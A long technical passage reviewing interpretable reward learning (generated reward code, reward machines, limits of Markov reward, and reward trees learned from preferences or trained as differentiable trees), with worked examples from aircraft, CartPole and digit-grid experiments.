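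Sapora and colleagues wrote the new tasks because a language model may have seen code for the public ones during its training. GRACE fell furthest short of the true reward on one of these new tasks, "Open the matching door", but one task isn't enough to show whether recalling code helped on the others.

High accuracy on held-out states does not guarantee a good reward function. With enough demonstrations, the learned functions scored every held-out expert state above every negative state in all the BabyAI tasks. Yet an agent trained on one of these functions succeeded less than half as often as an agent trained on the true reward. The negative examples came from a random agent, and a rule that separates an expert from a random agent may differ greatly from the rule the expert follows.

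A test on Android phones had a similar weakness. The positive examples were people using the clock app, and the negative ones came from other apps, such as the calculator. A function that only checked whether the clock was open would separate the two. The method reduces this risk by letting the language model discard clock states that don't complete the task, but the result then depends on the model's judgement of when the task is complete.

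On three of four simulated robot tasks, agents trained on GRACE's code did better than agents trained with GAIL on 200 demonstrations. On the fourth, Humanoid, which has the most complicated body, the better of two GRACE versions scored 5,921 and GAIL scored 6,521. This contradicts the paper's claim that GRACE matches or beats the baselines on every task. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers, and they say that networks remain better suited to inputs such as pixels. Each robot task took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

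### Can people read the code?

Researchers disagree about how interpretable generated reward programs are. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) calls them relatively interpretable and easy to modify, while *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) says that Eureka's approach lacks interpretability. Both can be right, because a person can follow each line of a long program and still lose track of what the program as a whole rewards. Very deep decision trees have the same problem.

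Hints that help the agent learn also make the code harder to interpret. In the task with two doors, an early GRACE function was correct but gave the agent so little guidance that it got stuck. The researchers asked the language model to add rewards for partial progress, and the agent then learned quickly. But a reader of the improved function has to work out which lines describe what the expert wanted and which help the agent learn, and the code needn't mark the difference. Additive rewards and linear weights can also contain hints, but language models produce them on request.

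To assess interpretability, Sapora and colleagues measured how often the functions reuse the same pieces of code. Reuse probably makes a program easier to read, but a more direct test would be to plant errors in learned programs and count how many of the errors people find.

Even a short, clear program depends on the measurements available to it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* warns that a generated reward can be precise and still wrong when its variables leave out something important about the task. The linear Chase reward without altitude had the same problem. Newer methods such as *PROF* (2025) improve the search for a reward function but don't supply missing measurements. *PROF* has a language model write several reward functions, then ranks them and refines the best.

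### Rewards that remember

Some of the programs above make the reward depend on the past, which no linear or additive reward over the current state can do. The Door-Key sketch, for example, checks whether the agent has already unlocked the door before setting a penalty for dropping the key. A reward machine tracks the past with as little memory as possible. It is a finite automaton, a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them, and each move can give a reward.

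Consider the task "visit A, then B" in a corridor where the agent starts in the middle, with A to the left and B to the right. Two rules are enough:

| Memory state | Event | New memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | agent reaches A | Waiting for B | 0 |
| Waiting for B | agent reaches B | Done | 1 |

All other events leave the memory unchanged and give no reward. If the agent goes to B, then A, then B again, the first visit to B gives no reward because the agent has not yet visited A. The second visit to B gives a reward of 1.

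Without discounting, a reward that depends only on the agent's position gives the same return for going to A and then B as for going to B and then A, because both trips involve the same positions. A policy that depends only on position also fails. The agent should go left the first time it is in the middle of the corridor and right the second time, but such a policy does the same thing every time. Making the memory state part of the state solves both problems. In the middle, the agent can then go left when it is waiting for A and right when it is waiting for B. Three positions and three memory states give nine combined states, and ordinary reinforcement learning works on them without changes.

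A reward with memory can also depend on how often something happens. Suppose a pilot may dip below altitude 50 for one step of a flight but not for two. Without memory or discounting, each step at altitude 45 gets the same penalty, so a reward that doesn't penalize one such step can't penalize two. A machine with the memory states "no dip yet" and "one dip used" can penalize only the second. The rule "never fly below 50" needs no memory. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 is enough, because the worst safe flight in Chase has a return of −800.

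A reward machine for a short task is about as readable as a reward can be, since a person can draw it and trace any trajectory through it. But Zhou and Li point out that large machines are cumbersome to design and hard to understand, and machines can grow quickly. A machine for visiting ten places in a fixed order needs 11 memory states, but if any order is allowed it needs 1,024, one for each set of places the agent may already have visited. A program can replace all of these states with a list of visited places and one line that checks its length.

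Drawing a reward machine also leaves open how much reward each transition should give. Rewarding the agent only at the end gives it little guidance, while rewarding steps along the way can make it linger on them. Zhou and Li write the machine as a sketch with these amounts left blank, so their method can also fill them in from demonstrations.

### What no Markov reward can express

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can capture, however complicated the function. They prove this for each of three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories.

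Their central example has two states and two actions. Picture an agent that alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The acceptable policies press red in one room and blue in the other, and it doesn't matter which way round. Write $V_{RB}$ for the expected return of pressing red in the first room and blue in the second. The presses in each room contribute separately to the return, so

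$$V_{RR} + V_{BB} = V_{RB} + V_{BR}.$$

This is the same identity that ruled out the additive reward, with rooms in place of features. If the two acceptable policies both earn the highest possible return $m$, the right side is $2m$. Neither policy on the left can earn more than $m$, so both must earn exactly $m$. Any Markov reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore also makes it optimal to press the same colour everywhere.

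Such tasks also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all their settings some of the sets had no Markov reward. Fewer sets had a Markov reward when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so these results are weak evidence of how often the problem comes up in practice.

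The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment and any task of these three kinds, either finds a Markov reward that works or determines that none exists. The algorithm may need arbitrary numbers as rewards. Limiting the reward to a fixed set of values would make it easier to read, but a version of the problem then becomes NP-hard.

### Which of these tasks memory resolves

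Adding memory of the last button pressed to the state solves the button task, because the reward can then be 1 whenever the agent presses the other colour. An agent that presses red in one room and blue in the other earns 1 at every step after the first, while an agent that presses the same colour everywhere earns nothing.

Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. Suppose gusts of wind can push the agent into any square. If always going right and always going up are both optimal, then right and up must both be optimal in every square, so an agent that switches between them does just as well. Here it is enough to remember the last move and pay 1 for repeating it. (Without wind, a Markov reward could pay for staying on the four straight lines from the starting square. It would fail only to rule out odd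 choices in squares that the agent never reaches.)

Adding memory to a reward function doesn't help it distinguish policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues give an example of two such policies, one acceptable and the other not. The two produce identical trajectories, so every reward computed from trajectories gives them the same return. This limit is harmless as long as the states really are unreachable.

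Preferences about chance are a more practical limit. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot would rather it choose between two streets by a coin toss each morning than always use the same one, so that neither street gets all the traffic. As with the robot's earlier coin flip, the mixture can't score higher than both of its parts. This holds even if the reward can depend on everything that has happened since the morning. Its memory would have to carry over from one day to the next, so that it could depend on yesterday's street as well as today's.

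*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the button task without memory by using two rewards and a minimum total for each. Pressing blue adds 1 to the first total and subtracts 1 from the second, and pressing red changes neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy is acceptable if its first total is at least 2 and its second at least −8. Always pressing red gives totals of 0 and 0, and always pressing blue gives 10 and −10, so both fail. Alternating passes, with a first total of about 4.7 or 5.3, depending on which room has the blue press.

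Together, the two limits require the agent to press blue sometimes but not always, a rule anyone can understand. Miura proves that rewards of this kind can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. However, the proof allows one reward for each unacceptable policy, and a grid with 16 squares and four moves has more than four billion deterministic policies. The limits also apply only to averages, so an agent that presses buttons at random meets both, with expected totals of 5 and −5, even though it presses the same colour in both rooms about half the time.

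## Reward trees learned from preferences

A reward tree sorts each step of behaviour with a series of yes-or-no questions and gives it the reward of the leaf it reaches. For Chase, the first question could be whether the altitude is below 50. If it is, the step gets −100 with no further questions. If not, the reward depends on questions about distance. A single question is enough to represent the altitude override, which linear and additive rewards can't reproduce exactly.

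Bewley and Lecue learned such trees from human preferences in 2021. In 2022, Bewley and colleagues refined the method and tried it on aircraft tasks. The trees are axis-aligned, meaning that each question compares one feature with one threshold. On a plot of distance against altitude, every leaf is therefore a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

A reward tree has the same form as the earlier table of 6,100 weights for Chase, but with one weight per leaf instead of one per state. The tree learner sets the boundaries between leaves, so it can group thousands of states into one leaf and apply a comparison to all of them.

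### Precision costs leaves

Inside a leaf the reward is flat, so a tree can only approximate a slope with a staircase. In the two-feature version of Chase, one leaf covers every altitude below 50. Above that, five leaves keep the tree within 5 points of the true reward:

| Distance | True reward | Leaf's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | −20 to −10 | −15 |
| 10 to 30 | −10 to 0 | −5 |
| 30 to 40 | −20 to −10 | −15 |
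| 40 to 50 | −30 to −20 | −25 |
| 50 to 60 | −40 to −30 | −35 |

That makes six leaves. Halving the allowed error doubles the number of leaves, so the tree needs 12 to stay within 2.5 points. It needs 30 to stay within 1 point.

Anyone can see from the six-leaf tree that the best distance is somewhere between 10 and 30. But an agent at distance 12 gains nothing by moving to 20, because both distances earn −5.

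Trees are worse at representing rewards that are sums of separate terms. The original Chase reward, for example, adds terms for distance, line of sight and roll. Dividing each of these three features into five ranges gives 125 combinations, each of which needs its own leaf, while an additive reward with the same ranges needs only 15 numbers. Trees are therefore better suited to a true reward with jumps and conditions than to one that adds up many gradually changing terms.

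### Estimating returns and sharing them out

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on these trees. A small change to a threshold usually moves no recorded step into another leaf, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) trains a softer kind of tree by gradient descent, while Bewley and Lecue split the problem into four stages.

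The first stage treats each flight as a single item and ignores what happens during it. The program estimates a return $g$ for every flight so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts the recorded comparisons as well as possible. Chess ratings are calculated in much the same way, using game results instead of comparisons.

These estimates give the order of the flights more reliably than the gaps between them. If a judge never makes a mistake, the fit keeps improving as the scores move further apart, so the gaps depend partly on when the program stops. Bewley and colleagues stop when the improvement becomes negligible and then rescale the returns. They also shift the returns so that the lowest or the highest is 0, which makes the leaf rewards all positive or all negative. The sign matters in tasks that can end early. In their landing task, an agent with positive rewards could collect more reward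 by delaying the landing.

The second stage turns the returns of whole flights into rewards for leaves. Suppose the tree already exists, flight $i$ has $T_i$ steps, and $n_{il}$ of them fall in leaf $l$. The leaf's reward is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$

To set a leaf's reward, the program divides each flight's return equally among its steps and averages the shares that fall in that leaf. For example, take two 10-step flights with returns of 10 and 0. Each step has a share of 1 in the better flight and 0 in the worse one. The better flight spends 8 steps in leaf 1 and 2 in leaf 2, and the worse flight does the reverse. Leaf 1 gets a reward of $(8\times1+2\times0)/10 = 0.8$ and leaf 2 gets 0.2. Summing these rewards over each flight's steps gives predicted returns of 6.8 and 3.2, which are in the right order but closer together than 10 and 0.

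One could instead solve for the leaf rewards that reproduce both returns exactly, which are about 1.33 and −0.33 here. But if the better flight spends 5 steps in leaf 1 and the worse flight spends 6, the two flights split their steps between the leaves in almost the same way. The averages are then close, at 0.45 and 0.56, while the exact solution jumps to −4 and 6. Bewley and Lecue found this sort of brittleness when they tried fitting the rewards by least squares. A leaf could get an extreme reward because one especially good or bad flight had passed through it for a single step.

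Averaging underestimates rare, serious faults, because a leaf's reward can never be worse than the average step of the worst flight that visits it. Suppose the program has perfectly estimated the returns of three 20-step flights in Chase. The first is perfect, with a return of 0. The second is perfect except for one step below altitude 50, for a return of −100. The third trails at distance 60 throughout, for a return of −800. Averaging spreads the second flight's −100 evenly over its 20 steps, so the low-altitude leaf gets −5 instead of −100. The leaf for distance 60 correctly gets −40. An agent trained on this tree would fly too low if that helped it catch up.

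### Growing and pruning the tree

The third stage builds the tree, starting from one leaf that gives every step the same reward. The program then tries every possible split, placing thresholds halfway between neighbouring recorded values, and keeps the one that helps most. By the end of an aircraft experiment there are about 4,000 recorded steps and 30 features, so there are up to 120,000 candidate splits. Growth stops when no single split helps or the tree has 100 leaves.

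The criterion for choosing splits turned out to matter a lot. Bewley and Lecue chose the split that most reduced the variance of returns within leaves, which is the standard method for growing regression trees and has fast software. Bewley and colleagues instead chose the split that most reduced the number of comparisons the tree got wrong, counting ties as wrong.

The two can disagree. Suppose one leaf holds equal numbers of steps with shares of 10 and 6, and another holds equal numbers with shares of 1 and 0.8. Separating the steps in the first leaf removes 400 times as much variance. But if other parts of the tree already put the first pair of flights in the right order, that split corrects no comparisons, while splitting the second leaf could correct one. Splitting on variance adds leaves to separate large differences in return even when the tree already ranks the flights correctly. In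 the experiments, the trees that split on variance also grew quickly at the start, when there were few comparisons to justify the extra leaves.

Bewley and colleagues also tried splitting on the Bradley–Terry loss, which accounts for how confident each prediction is. They found this much slower and more prone to overfitting.

In the fourth stage, the program removes splits one at a time until only one leaf remains, at each step choosing the removal that leaves the fewest wrong comparisons. From all the trees along the way, it picks the one with the smallest value of

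$$\text{error} + 0.005 \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

If the error is the fraction of wrong comparisons, as in the paper's plots, an extra leaf must correct at least 5 comparisons in 1,000 to be worth keeping.

All four stages run again after every flight. The agent flies once, the judge compares the new flight with about five earlier ones, and the program grows a new tree for the agent's next flight. The agent plans ahead with a learned simulator of the aircraft, which saves time. On one task, the planner needed 200 flights and less than an hour. A more common learning algorithm needed about 50,000 flights and nine hours to do as well, and a human judge would have spent most of those nine hours waiting.

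### Trees against networks on three aircraft tasks

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three tasks. In Follow, the agent must turn round and fly in formation with a jet on a straight course, and the true reward is linear in three features. Chase is the running example with its original four terms. In Land, the agent must make a safe approach to a runway, and the true reward has 11 linear terms and four penalties that apply only under certain conditions.

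A program made the comparisons using the true rewards, without errors. Each method had ten runs, each with 1,000 comparisons over 200 flights. Regret is the true return lost by training on the learned reward instead of the true one, divided by the loss from flying at random. A regret of 0 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and 1 means it was no better than random. The table gives the median regret of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

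| Task | Neural network | Tree, split on comparison errors | Tree, split on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The networks had the lowest median regret on every task. Splitting on comparison errors gave lower median regret than splitting on variance in every case, though only slightly lower on Land. The resulting trees had about 20 leaves, which a person can read in a few minutes.

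The negative numbers mean agents did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may give the agent more useful guidance along the way. This is plausible because the planner looks only ten steps ahead.

The difference in median regret between the network and the better tree is 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes more complex and nonlinear. They say this needs further experiments, although in their conclusion they say they found evidence for it. There is good reason to expect it, since a tree can copy a jump with one split but needs many small steps to approximate a slope. But three tasks can't establish a trend, particularly when they also differ in their goals, starting positions and flight lengths.

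A tree is also a strange choice for Follow, because a linear model could represent the task's reward exactly with three weights and would be easier to read than a tree with 20 leaves. The experiments didn't include a linear model, so they show how much performance a tree loses compared with a network but not whether a simpler readable model would have done better.

On Follow and Land, the trees reproduced the comparisons better than the networks did, yet agents trained on the trees' rewards performed worse. This may be partly because the tree-growing algorithm chooses splits to get these comparisons right, whereas the networks are trained to minimize a smoother loss. The comparisons also cover only past flights, and the agent must use the reward to find better ones.

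Regret can also exaggerate a difference in behavior. On Follow, the agent trained on the best tree flew almost exactly like the one trained on the best network, although the tree's regret was 0.057. On Chase, the agent trained on the best tree broke the altitude limit in only 8 of 500 flights.

Neither method was very sensitive to the amount or quality of the data. With only a quarter of the comparisons or a quarter of the flights, there was no major drop in performance, and the judge could get about 20% of the comparisons wrong before performance fell significantly. The networks usually performed better, but their advantage tended to shrink as conditions got harder.

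### Reading the Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues then examined the Chase tree with the lowest regret, which has 17 leaves. Its regret of −0.011 means that agents trained on it did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, so performance alone gave no reason to suspect a problem.

The tree contains the altitude limit, with a threshold at 50 and a low reward below it. It also uses the other three features of the true reward, mostly in the right direction. But its lowest threshold on distance is 43.3, so its distance rules treat 20 and 0 the same. They reward the follower for getting closer, with no penalty for getting close enough to hit the leader.

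Bewley and colleagues suspect that the comparisons included too few flights at close range. Such a tree could be good enough for a follower that never gets very close, but a faster aircraft might fly into the leader. An engineer who knows that pilots want a distance of 20 can spot the missing rule from the thresholds, without running any flights.

The tree also uses features that are not part of the true reward, a sign of causal confusion. For example, it penalizes moving away from the leader. This may help a follower that starts far away by encouraging it to close the gap, but it would be a bad rule for a follower at distance 5, which should back off.

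Two leaves have more specific problems. Leaf 13 applies beyond distance 73 and contains a single step, which comes from the eighth-best flight of the 200. The averaging formula gives that step its flight's high average, so the leaf's reward is too high for the position. Leaf 16 contains a wide mixture of steps, including several with very low true reward, and Bewley and colleagues suggest splitting it again at altitude 50. The altitude rule therefore probably doesn't cover the whole tree. Readers can easily miss this, because a question in a tree applies only to the branch below it. A rule that should hold everywhere must come first or appear in every branch.

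An engineer can trace each of these faults to its source in the data. The leaf for low altitude, for example, contains 30 steps from four flights. The data include 49 comparisons between a flight that visited this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf above altitude 50, and in all 49 the judge preferred the flight that stayed out of the low leaf. Tracing is possible because a leaf's reward is by definition an average over known flights, whereas methods for tracing a neural reward to its training data, like that of Liu and colleagues, infer which comparisons mattered from how similar they are.

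The same numbers may explain how the tree learned the altitude rule despite the weakness of averaging. The four flights averaged 7.5 steps below the limit of 50, so their returns were bad enough to give the leaf a low reward. If pilots had dipped below the limit for only one step at a time, the penalty could have been far too small.

A tree can also be used to explain the score of a particular flight. One of the rare flights that broke the altitude limit passes through four leaves in its 20 steps. The reward rises gradually over the first 16 steps as the follower closes in, then drops sharply when the altitude falls below 50. Bewley and colleagues turned this into a few lines of text like those an instructor might give a trainee pilot.

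### Comparisons made by people

A program made the comparisons behind all the aircraft results, but the 2021 paper also used human comparisons. Bewley and Lecue tested four simulated tasks with 600 to 620 comparisons each, which they estimated would take one person about an hour. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, steering through a maze past lava to reach food, and driving a car to a goal. When a program made the comparisons, the trained agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all four tasks.

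They then collected comparisons from 62 people through a survey. The agents learned the pendulum and landing tasks nearly as well as before, but not the maze or the car. The participants had ranked those two tasks as the hardest of the four to judge.

The trees showed what had gone wrong. In the car task, the top of the tree sensibly gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Below that, the tree penalized the car for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded it for facing away from the goal. The car always started in the corridor facing right, so most successful drives in the data went straight ahead. People had preferred those drives because they reached the goal, but equal sharing also gave credit to everything else the drives had in common.

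The maze tree had a similar fault, assigning a high reward to the entire upper third of the maze. Most recorded attempts that entered this area went on to the food, so the data barely distinguished getting close to the food from reaching it.

These attempts came from an agent trained on the true reward, which nobody would have in practice. In a second experiment, one person compared an agent's attempts while the agent was still learning. At first, Bewley and Lecue fixed the reward after 100 attempts and kept training the agent. The agent soon scored well on the learned reward, but its true performance gradually declined. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more attempts solved this in both tasks they tried, the maze and the lander.

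The two lander trees show the effect of the extra time. The first run's tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, and the spacecraft crashed. The second run's tree penalized falling faster than 0.55, and the landings became softer. A reader of the first tree could have asked why speed didn't matter near the ground. But these results come from one participant and two tasks, so they are more an illustration than a test.

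None of the trees learned from human comparisons contained a split on the agent's actions. People seem to have judged the agent by where it was and how it was moving, not by the actions it took.

Real pilots have yet to judge any of the flights. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) presents the aircraft work as a way to capture what expert pilots know but can't put into words. It reports the same experiments and regrets, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its most interesting proposal is to learn a separate tree for each pilot and compare the trees, which could show where experts disagree or contradict themselves. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (January 2024), still lists thorough evaluations with users in real settings as future work.

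### Greedy growth

Both versions of the method grow the tree greedily, choosing the best next split without considering what later splits could add. This can fail even when a very small tree would be perfect. In the example of the driver who should speed on an empty road and slow down near police, suppose the data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of drive, fast or slow and with or without police. Splitting on speed puts one good and one bad kind of drive on each side, so both leaves get the same reward and every comparison remains a tie. Splitting on police does the same. No single split reduces the error, so the tree stops growing at one leaf, although four leaves would get everything right.

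Real data are seldom so evenly balanced, and usually some first split helps a little. But the choice of split can then depend on luck. Suppose a split on distance corrects 212 comparisons and a split on altitude corrects 211. Two more comparisons could reverse the order, which might change every split further down the tree.

Features that measure almost the same thing make this worse. The aircraft features include both the distance to the other jet and the horizontal distance to it, which are nearly equal when the jets fly at similar altitudes. Swapping one for the other in a tree can leave its predictions almost unchanged but give the reader a different explanation.

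Bewley and Lecue originally updated the existing tree after each batch of comparisons, so people could follow its history and see, for example, four leaves merge into one. Bewley and colleagues found that this locked the method into poor early choices, so they regrow the tree from scratch each time. They report that the rules still tend to stabilize, because each new flight changes the data less than the last. But someone who reads the tree early in training may have to make sense of a new one a few flights later.

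Bewley and colleagues compared how the final models from different runs ranked a common set of flights. The trees were about as consistent with one another as the networks were, except on Follow, where the networks were more consistent. But two trees can rank flights similarly while using different rules, and a reader needs the rules to be stable too. The thesis lists better tree-learning algorithms among its open problems.

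### Better comparisons and other kinds of tree

The missing distance of 20 in the Chase tree points to a simpler improvement, which is to choose the comparisons more carefully. Bewley and colleagues compared each new flight with random earlier ones, and they suggest that choosing the comparisons actively could help. The 2021 method already did this by keeping a measure of uncertainty for every leaf and favouring flights whose return could plausibly be high. This made it more likely to find and correct rewards that were set too high.

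Work on learning trees from preferences has continued in interactive multiobjective optimization, where a person helps a program search for a good design by comparing candidates that score differently on several objectives. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists a 2023 method that uses a decision tree, a 2024 method that uses decision rules, and a 2025 method that uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. The forest can be used to choose informative comparisons, but the paper rates its interpretability as medium and that of the single tree and the rules as high. Bewley and Lecue's leaf uncertainties suggest that a single tree can also be used to choose informative comparisons.

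The 2023 tree in that list also shows that a tree's inputs can remove its main advantage. It splits on the difference between two candidates on each objective, not on the values themselves. The paper points out that this assumes a constant trade-off across the whole range. Like a linear reward, such a tree can't represent that a distance of 20 is best.

The 2021 method remains a standard reference for rewards that train agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it among the interpretable reward functions, along with finite automata and rewards that other researchers simplified after learning.

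### Thirty features made by hand

A reward tree is only as readable as its features. For the aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues consulted engineers with experience in flight simulation and reduced the 78 numbers that describe a step to 30 features, including the distance between the jets, the angle to the leader and the aircraft's roll. The true rewards use only these features, so the learner had all the inputs it needed. For Chase, it still had to find the four relevant features among the 30, but this was easier than working from raw measurements.

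Without such features, the trees would be much larger. A tree can check "closer than 43.3" with one question if distance is an input. If it has only the coordinates of the two jets, the same condition describes a sphere that moves with the leader, which the tree has to approximate with boxes. Even "faster than the leader" takes a series of questions to approximate if the two speeds are separate inputs, but only one if their difference is a feature. Some researchers allow questions that combine several features, but Bewley and colleagues avoid these because they are far harder to read when there are 30 features to combine.

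Trees are even harder to interpret when their inputs are images, because a question about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) says that earlier tree methods for policies needed hand-made features or structured inputs, and it uses models that process both images and text to remove this limitation. The same approach could supply features for reward trees. A person could then read the question "Is the follower closer than 43.3?", but a network would measure the distance, and the tree would not show any error in that measurement.

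## Differentiable decision trees

Kalra and Brown (2022), in *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, tackle two limits of earlier reward trees: greedy growth and the need for hand-made features. Splits in their trees work by probability, so gradient descent can train a whole tree at once, and the inputs can be raw images. Most of their results appear in the expanded 2024 version, *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*

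### Splitting by probability

Each node in such a tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of going left:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability changes. The design is older than its use for rewards. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Suárez and Lutsko (1999).

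Suppose a tree for Chase has one split, on altitude $a$. The left leaf, for low flight, has reward −100, and the right leaf has reward 0. The probability of going left is the logistic function of $0.2\,(50-a)$. The soft reward averages the two leaves' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. The hard reward is the reward of the more likely leaf.

| Altitude | Probability of "too low" | Soft reward | Hard reward |
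|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 88% | −88 | −100 |
| 45 | 73% | −73 | −100 |
| 55 | 27% | −27 | 0 |
| 60 | 12% | −12 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.2% | −0.2 | 0 |

The hard reward is the rule that pilots wanted. The soft reward is easier to learn from because it increases as an aircraft climbs from 40, while the hard reward stays at −100 until the aircraft reaches 50. But the soft reward also increases as the aircraft climbs from 55 to 80, which the pilots did not ask for.

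Training needs the soft version because gradient descent can adjust the threshold only if moving it changes the reward. Moving the threshold from 50 to 51 changes the soft reward at altitude 55 from −27 to −31 but leaves the hard reward there unchanged. Making the split ten times steeper would make the two rewards almost equal, but the same move would then change the soft reward at 55 by only 0.03, and training would become extremely slow.

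In a larger tree, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. If $P^\ell(x)$ is that product for leaf $\ell$ and $r^\ell$ is the leaf's reward, the soft reward is

$$r(x) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\,r^\ell.$$

The designer fixes the depth in advance, and a tree of depth $d$ has $2^d-1$ internal nodes and $2^d$ leaves. Kalra and Brown add up the soft rewards along each trajectory and minimise the usual Bradley–Terry loss, adjusting every node and leaf together. Training can therefore find a split that helps only in combination with another, which growing the tree greedily can miss.

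The hard reward comes from the leaf with the highest path probability, which isn't always the leaf a reader would reach by following the more likely branch at each node. Suppose the first node sends a case left with probability 0.55, the left node splits evenly, and the right node sends a case to one of its leaves with probability 0.9. The two left leaves each have a path probability of 0.275, but the more likely right leaf has 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, so the hard reward comes from that leaf even though the first node favours the left branch.

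### Two kinds of leaf

The designer also chooses how a leaf stores its reward. A class leaf has a list of permitted rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and learns a probability for each. Its soft output is the average of these rewards weighted by their probabilities, and its hard output is the most probable reward. The two can differ widely. For example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.35 give a soft output of 1.5 but a hard output of 0. An interpolation leaf needs only a minimum and a maximum, and learns a point between them. Its reward is the same in both modes, so switching the tree from soft to hard output changes only which leaves contribute to the predicted reward.

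### CartPole and silent misalignment

In CartPole, an agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole upright. Kalra and Brown gave a reward of 1 for each step on which the pole was within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. Each attempt lasted 200 steps, even if the pole fell. A program used this true reward to compare 2,000 pairs of 20-step clips from an agent that acted at random. In those clips the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge, so the comparisons provided little evidence about the limit on the cart's position.

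They fitted a tree with three nodes and four class leaves, and a small neural network for comparison. They then trained agents on each reward, starting the cart either near the centre, as in the data, or between 2.35 and 2.45, at the edge of the permitted range. The table gives the average true return over ten training runs.

| Starting position | Tree, soft | Tree, hard | Network | True reward |
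|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| Edge | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

When the cart started at the centre, agents trained on the hard tree's reward got perfect scores. Agents trained on the network's reward had a lower average, but this is weak evidence against networks because in three of the ten runs the agent seems to have learned the task and then lost the ability. When the cart started at the edge, agents trained on either learned reward balanced the pole but let the cart leave the permitted range.

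Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, after silent bugs that don't crash a program. The learned reward is wrong, but behaviour trained on it looks right in the training conditions. Unlike the spinning robot arm that Tien and colleagues found, this failure can't be seen in ordinary use, because someone watching the CartPole agent from its usual start would see 200 perfect steps.

The error was visible in the tree before any agent trained on it. Each node's routing probability can be plotted as a coloured map of cart position against pole angle. In these maps, routing depended almost entirely on the angle, and no boundary marked the ends of the cart's permitted range.

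This example illustrates well why it is useful to read a reward, but it doesn't show that doing so requires a tree. The reward has only two inputs, so an engineer could plot the network's output on the same kind of map and see the same gap. Kalra and Brown also knew which limit to look for.

They attribute the missing rule to the data, but the tree was also small. The permitted region is a rectangle, and an ordinary tree needs four thresholds to enclose one. This tree had three nodes, so it could at best approximate the region. The network was much less constrained and also missed the limit, so the data were probably the main cause. Still, an engineer who finds such a gap would have to check both explanations, because collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix a tree that is too shallow.

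### Rewards from handwritten digits

In the next test, an agent moves around a grid in which each square shows an image of a handwritten digit, and the digit's value is the reward for being there. The learner receives only the 28 by 28 pixel images and comparisons between paths. One version has a 5 by 5 grid with the digits 0 to 3 and a tree with three nodes, and the other has a 10 by 10 grid with all ten digits and a tree with 15 nodes. The table gives the return of agents trained on each learned reward, as a percentage of the best possible return.

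| Digits | Class leaves, soft | Class leaves, hard | Interpolation leaves, soft | Interpolation leaves, hard | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 71.7% | 71.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

Trees with interpolation leaves came close to the network. A random policy scored about 8%, so even the trees with class leaves had learned something useful, but in the smaller grid their hard outputs were always 0 or 3. With soft output, both kinds of tree can represent exactly the same rewards, because a class leaf's average can also be any number between 0 and 3. So the flexibility in learning real-valued rewards that Kalra and Brown credit can't fully explain the advantage of interpolation leaves, and the 27-point difference must come from how training went.

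On an even simpler grid, with only 0s and 1s, the class tree scored 92.4% and the interpolation tree 99.98%, even though the soft formulas for the two kinds of leaf are identical when only two rewards are permitted. This suggests that scores can vary by several points for reasons other than the leaf formula, so differences of a few points between a tree and a network shouldn't be taken very seriously.

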